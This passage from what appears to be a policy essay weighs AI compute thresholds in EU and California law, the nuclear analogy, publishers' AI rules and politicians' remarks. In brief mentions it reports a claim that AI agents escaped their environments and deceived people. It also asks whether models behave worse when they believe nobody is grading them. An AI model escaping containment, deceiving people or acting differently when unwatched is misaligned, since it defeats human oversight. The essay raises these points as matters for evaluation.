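| 70 billion | 24 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | Just | No |
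| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Just |

The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a model whose estimate falls close to the threshold could actually be on the other side of it.

California's compute threshold comes from SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines by compute alone, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is the less flexible of the two laws, because a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has no procedure for arguing that the model is too weak to matter. But its threshold is ten times higher, so it covers fewer models.

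### What the count leaves out

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it is only loosely related to what the finished product can do. Someone who heard only about these compute thresholds might conclude that more compute means more danger and that a model below the threshold is safe.

The count leaves out the computation a system uses while it answers. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match models above it if its users let it reason for long enough. Its main qualification is that many methods stopped helping after a while, so a model of GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in this computation. The essay suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models with post-training that lets them benefit from long reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table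 would then need scrutiny if it had such training.

Giving a model tools can also improve its performance without adding to its training compute. Lin cites a language model that could query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genetics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, creates a bigger gap. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model in the table generates a trillion tokens of unpublished training text for a model with 8 billion parameters. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10²² operations. The Commission also counts the roughly 8 × 10²³ operations used to generate the text, but not the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations that trained the large model. The counted total is less than a tenth of the EU's threshold, although the small model may have gained much of the large one's ability.

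Compute is an even worse guide to changes in behaviour. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The researchers who made GPT-4o malicious used 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example were 500 tokens long, the same training on a 400-billion-parameter model would use less than a millionth of that limit. The limit sensibly spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it can't be used to identify the modifications that matter most for safety.

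### What the drafters knew

The EU acknowledged most of this when explaining its rule. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" for a model's abilities, and the Commission's guidelines call it an "imperfect proxy".

The 10²⁵ line also creates only a presumption, which a company can contest by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, for example by presenting benchmark results. A company that expects to cross the line has to notify the Commission within two weeks. It has to supply the evidence for any challenge, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Promising good safeguards won't exempt a model, because the Commission believes a model with safeguards still poses risks that need ongoing assessment.

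The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the official list of considerations. The list starts with parameters, data and compute, which mostly repeat the formula. But it also includes the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which could catch some of what the formula misses.

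There are still good reasons to start with compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that a company can estimate compute before it trains a model, that outsiders can check the figure, and that high compute identifies the companies with the most money. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists. A research summary with the same main title from the Centre for the Governance of AI recommends using compute to find models that need a closer look, then basing safety measures on the results. Similarly, a tax office might audit every return above a certain income without assuming that all high earners cheat.

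The drafters' defence is weaker on keeping the threshold up to date. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, and Erben and colleagues report that the link between compute and ability has weakened as developers rely more on run-time reasoning and on training data generated by other models. They suggest setting the threshold to cover the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The law requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary. The EU amended the Act in May 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, but the threshold in Article 51 is still 10²⁵.

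One alternative is to measure ability directly. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining scores on several benchmarks and comparing the result with a reference model. But benchmarks also go out of date, because they stop separating the strongest models once all of them answer nearly every question correctly. Benchmark scores come too late for a rule that has to apply before training.

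Mistakes in either direction now have more serious consequences. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

This example therefore doesn't support the idea that a misconception shaped the law. A misconception could still arise later, if a journalist or minister hears that a model is below the "systemic risk" line and takes that as a finding that it is safe. That would fit the first step of the three-step hypothesis, with the law as the simplified explanation, but nobody has shown that this happens.

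### Bombs, reactors and chips

The nuclear comparison is less precise than a threshold, and people use it more to argue for rules than to write them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some are about bombs and the arms race, others about the safety of power stations, and others about the years before 1945, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible but nobody had built one.

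The nuclear analogy transfers best to AI when it is about controlling a scarce ingredient. A bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make and which inspectors can track. Training a leading AI model needs many advanced chips, which few companies can make, so governments could monitor chips much as they monitor uranium. In both cases, the prediction is that a group without the ingredient can't build the dangerous technology.

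The comparison fails in ways that affect this prediction. Chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. The bigger difference is that a trained model is a file. Once somebody releases or steals the weights, other people can copy them and run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the uranium. Hatz also lists non-physical differences: private companies lead AI development, the technology has uses throughout the economy, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has given governments a common view of the danger.

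AI and nuclear weapons both depend on a scarce ingredient, but people who compare them can draw conclusions that this similarity doesn't support. Someone who pictures a bomb may expect the danger to come from a government that decides to use AI, and overlook a system that causes harm nobody intended. Someone else may reason that the great powers will manage AI as well as they have managed nuclear weapons, since they have avoided nuclear war since 1945.

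Critics often say that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to be useful. Hatz replies that many writers use it in ways that don't require close similarity, such as borrowing concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the theory of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from seeking dominance through AI because each could sabotage the other's project. Stating the idea this way at least makes clear that it can work only if each side can find out what the other is building.

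Another use is to learn from failures. After World War II, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites one account in which the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that froze one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason. This is probably the most reliable kind of lesson in the review, because it depends on how governments treat their rivals and very little on how bombs or language models work.

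The remaining use Hatz identifies is to widen the range of ideas that people take seriously. Statesmen once discussed handing atomic energy to an international body, so proposing something similar for AI seems less eccentric. That is a reason to discuss the idea, but not evidence that it would work, and the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed.

Hatz's selection of works may make the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is. The review covers only works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and leaves out those that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. That is reasonable for a review of lessons, but it favours writers who already found the analogy worthwhile. Even so, most of the writers who considered an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, stressed its limitations. Hatz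 also didn't test what politicians infer when they hear the comparison, so the review is not evidence for any of the three steps.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that policymakers have fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and that the resulting rules overlap and conflict. They concede that institutions normally learn by analogy, often successfully. Conflicting rules also aren't evidence that anyone misunderstood AI. A government might use product-safety procedures for chatbots simply because it already has inspectors who know how to run them.

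Their own proposal is to treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, states and companies. This new picture raises the same questions as the nuclear comparison about what it predicts and where it fails. It could draw attention to systems that make decisions without much supervision, but it could also lead someone to overlook the company that chose the system's instructions. Lin describes a Canadian case in which an airline suggested that its chatbot was responsible for the misinformation it gave. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable.

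### Publishers' instructions to authors

Lin has the most specific evidence that misconceptions have entered rules. He examined what SAGE, a large academic publisher, and two psychology associations, the APS and the APA, were telling authors about AI in April 2026, and linked their wording to the misconceptions he had described. His readings vary in how fair they are:

| Wording | Lin's objection | Is it fair? |
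|---|---|---|
| Language models can write content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible" (APS) | It presents the models as mere producers of text and ignores tools and checking | Mostly not, because "can" leaves room for sound science as well |
| Some models learn only from text before a certain date and "therefore present an incomplete picture" (APS) | It overlooks systems that search for newer material | Yes |
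| Models "could inadvertently reproduce significant text chunks" (SAGE) | It suggests a store of copied text and neglects borrowed ideas and arguments | Partly, since copying does happen but isn't the only risk |
| The organisation running the AI "will likely have access to" what people enter (APA) | It lumps together products that store data in different ways | Mostly not |
| AI is "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking" (SAGE and APS) | It builds a theory of the mind into a rule | Yes |

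The APA's wording is about who runs the AI, and it is more defensible than Lin allows. If a researcher uses a commercial chatbot, the company probably can see what she types. The wording is still true if she runs a model on her university's computers, because the university is then the organisation with access. Lin's suggested question of where the data goes and who can read it would still make a better rule. A journal that banned reviewers from showing manuscripts to any AI would also ban a model on the reviewer's own laptop, even though the manuscript can stay on that laptop.

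SAGE also made the point about training dates, but wrote only that "some" models "might" have this limit, "potentially" resulting in gaps. Those qualifications make it hard to find a false belief in the sentence. The APS wrote "therefore", which makes the training date the cause of an incomplete answer. That is wrong for a system that looks up new papers before it replies.

Lin's strongest objection is to the policies' claim about creative and critical thinking. The claim is unqualified, and no result could count against it because the policies don't specify any task that AI would fail. Lin partly agrees with the claim, since he also thinks that current models lack human-like understanding, but he argues that a rule for authors shouldn't depend on whether it is true. A journal can require people to take responsibility for their articles whether or not a machine could have written them.

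That is true of most of these rules. Lin himself approves of the requirements to disclose the use of AI, check citations and protect confidential material, which also make sense on a more accurate picture of AI. He also quotes only short extracts, and an extract about copying doesn't show that a publisher has forgotten about paraphrase. The wording is decent evidence that simple pictures circulate in institutions, but much weaker evidence that they have led to bad rules.

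Journal policies on AI may have had little effect on authors, which would limit the damage from any misconception in the policies' wording. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. AI-assisted writing kept increasing, few authors disclosed it, and it was not detectably less common in journals with a policy than in those without one.

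### What politicians have said

Finding out how politicians themselves reason about AI would be more direct, but their public remarks are a poor guide because they usually give a conclusion without the picture of AI behind it, if there is one. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recount that at the 2025 Paris summit, US Vice President Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" as no way to win the future of AI. That is an argument about competition, and someone who understood machine learning perfectly could make it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a report that President Trump had called existential risk from AI a "hoax", which doesn't show how he thinks AI works either.

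Uuk's newsletter reports that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, cited cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environments and deceived people. Arguing from incidents is better than arguing from a slogan, but a few incidents can't show how often such things happen. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. He used the analogies to ask a question and didn't claim that either one settled it.

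None of these four remarks shows a politician reasoning from "it only predicts the next word" to "so it is safe", or from "it is like a bomb" to "so it will kill us". Four remarks also can't establish how common such reasoning is, especially since politicians choose their words for an audience.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) point out in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that many AI terms have both a narrow technical meaning and a richer everyday one. An official may take an "aligned" model to be one that shares society's values, when its developer may mean only that it scored well on a particular measure of people's preferences. LaCroix and colleagues argue that companies benefit from the richer meaning and can retreat to the narrow one when challenged. Their argument is philosophical, and they didn't test what officials understood.

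A trial like those on students and the public would be hard to run on politicians. It would need about 620 people to detect a 5-point increase in overconfidence, and the US Congress has only 535 voting members. Researchers could more realistically recruit legislative staff, who read the briefings and often write the questions. Asking staff to explain how AI works might make them more modest, but it probably wouldn't change their positions, judging by the attempts to repeat Fernbach's policy experiments.

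### Questions for a briefing

An official can check a briefing without waiting for such a trial. Suppose a committee hears two experts on the 70-billion-parameter model. One says it is safe because it only predicts text and is below the EU's threshold. The other says releasing it would be like handing out nuclear weapons.

Claims about what an AI can do depend on which system is meant. Both experts might be describing the bare model, while the company plans to sell an agent that can search the web, run programs and reason for an hour. Results also depend on the people using the system. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher on medical diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources, yet doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those without it. In a later trial, where doctor and AI first made separate assessments, doctors scored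 82–85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. A claim about "GPT-4" would have been too vague to predict either result.

**What do you predict it will do?** The reassuring expert, who says the agent "only predicts text", could predict that it will fail to break into a copy of a typical company network in each of 100 attempts. The alarming expert, who says "it is like a bomb", could predict that it will succeed at least ten times. Neither description is a prediction by itself. If an expert says that the model is "aligned", the official can similarly ask how often it will refuse a particular harmful request.

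**What result would change your mind?** The experts should answer before anyone runs the test, because a result is easy to explain away afterwards. They should also agree on what the test can detect, since an agent that occasionally succeeds could still fail 100 times in a row. If an expert says that no result would change their mind, their conclusion probably rests on something else, such as distrust of the company or a belief that any delay would help a rival country. Those can be good reasons, but the committee should then ask about those reasons rather than how the model works.

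The hardest claims to evaluate are about systems that nobody has built, such as the claim that a much more powerful AI would resist control. No test today can settle that claim. The official can still ask the expert what it implies about existing models, for instance whether they behave worse when the context indicates that nobody is grading them, and how much the expert's estimate would change if tests showed that they don't.
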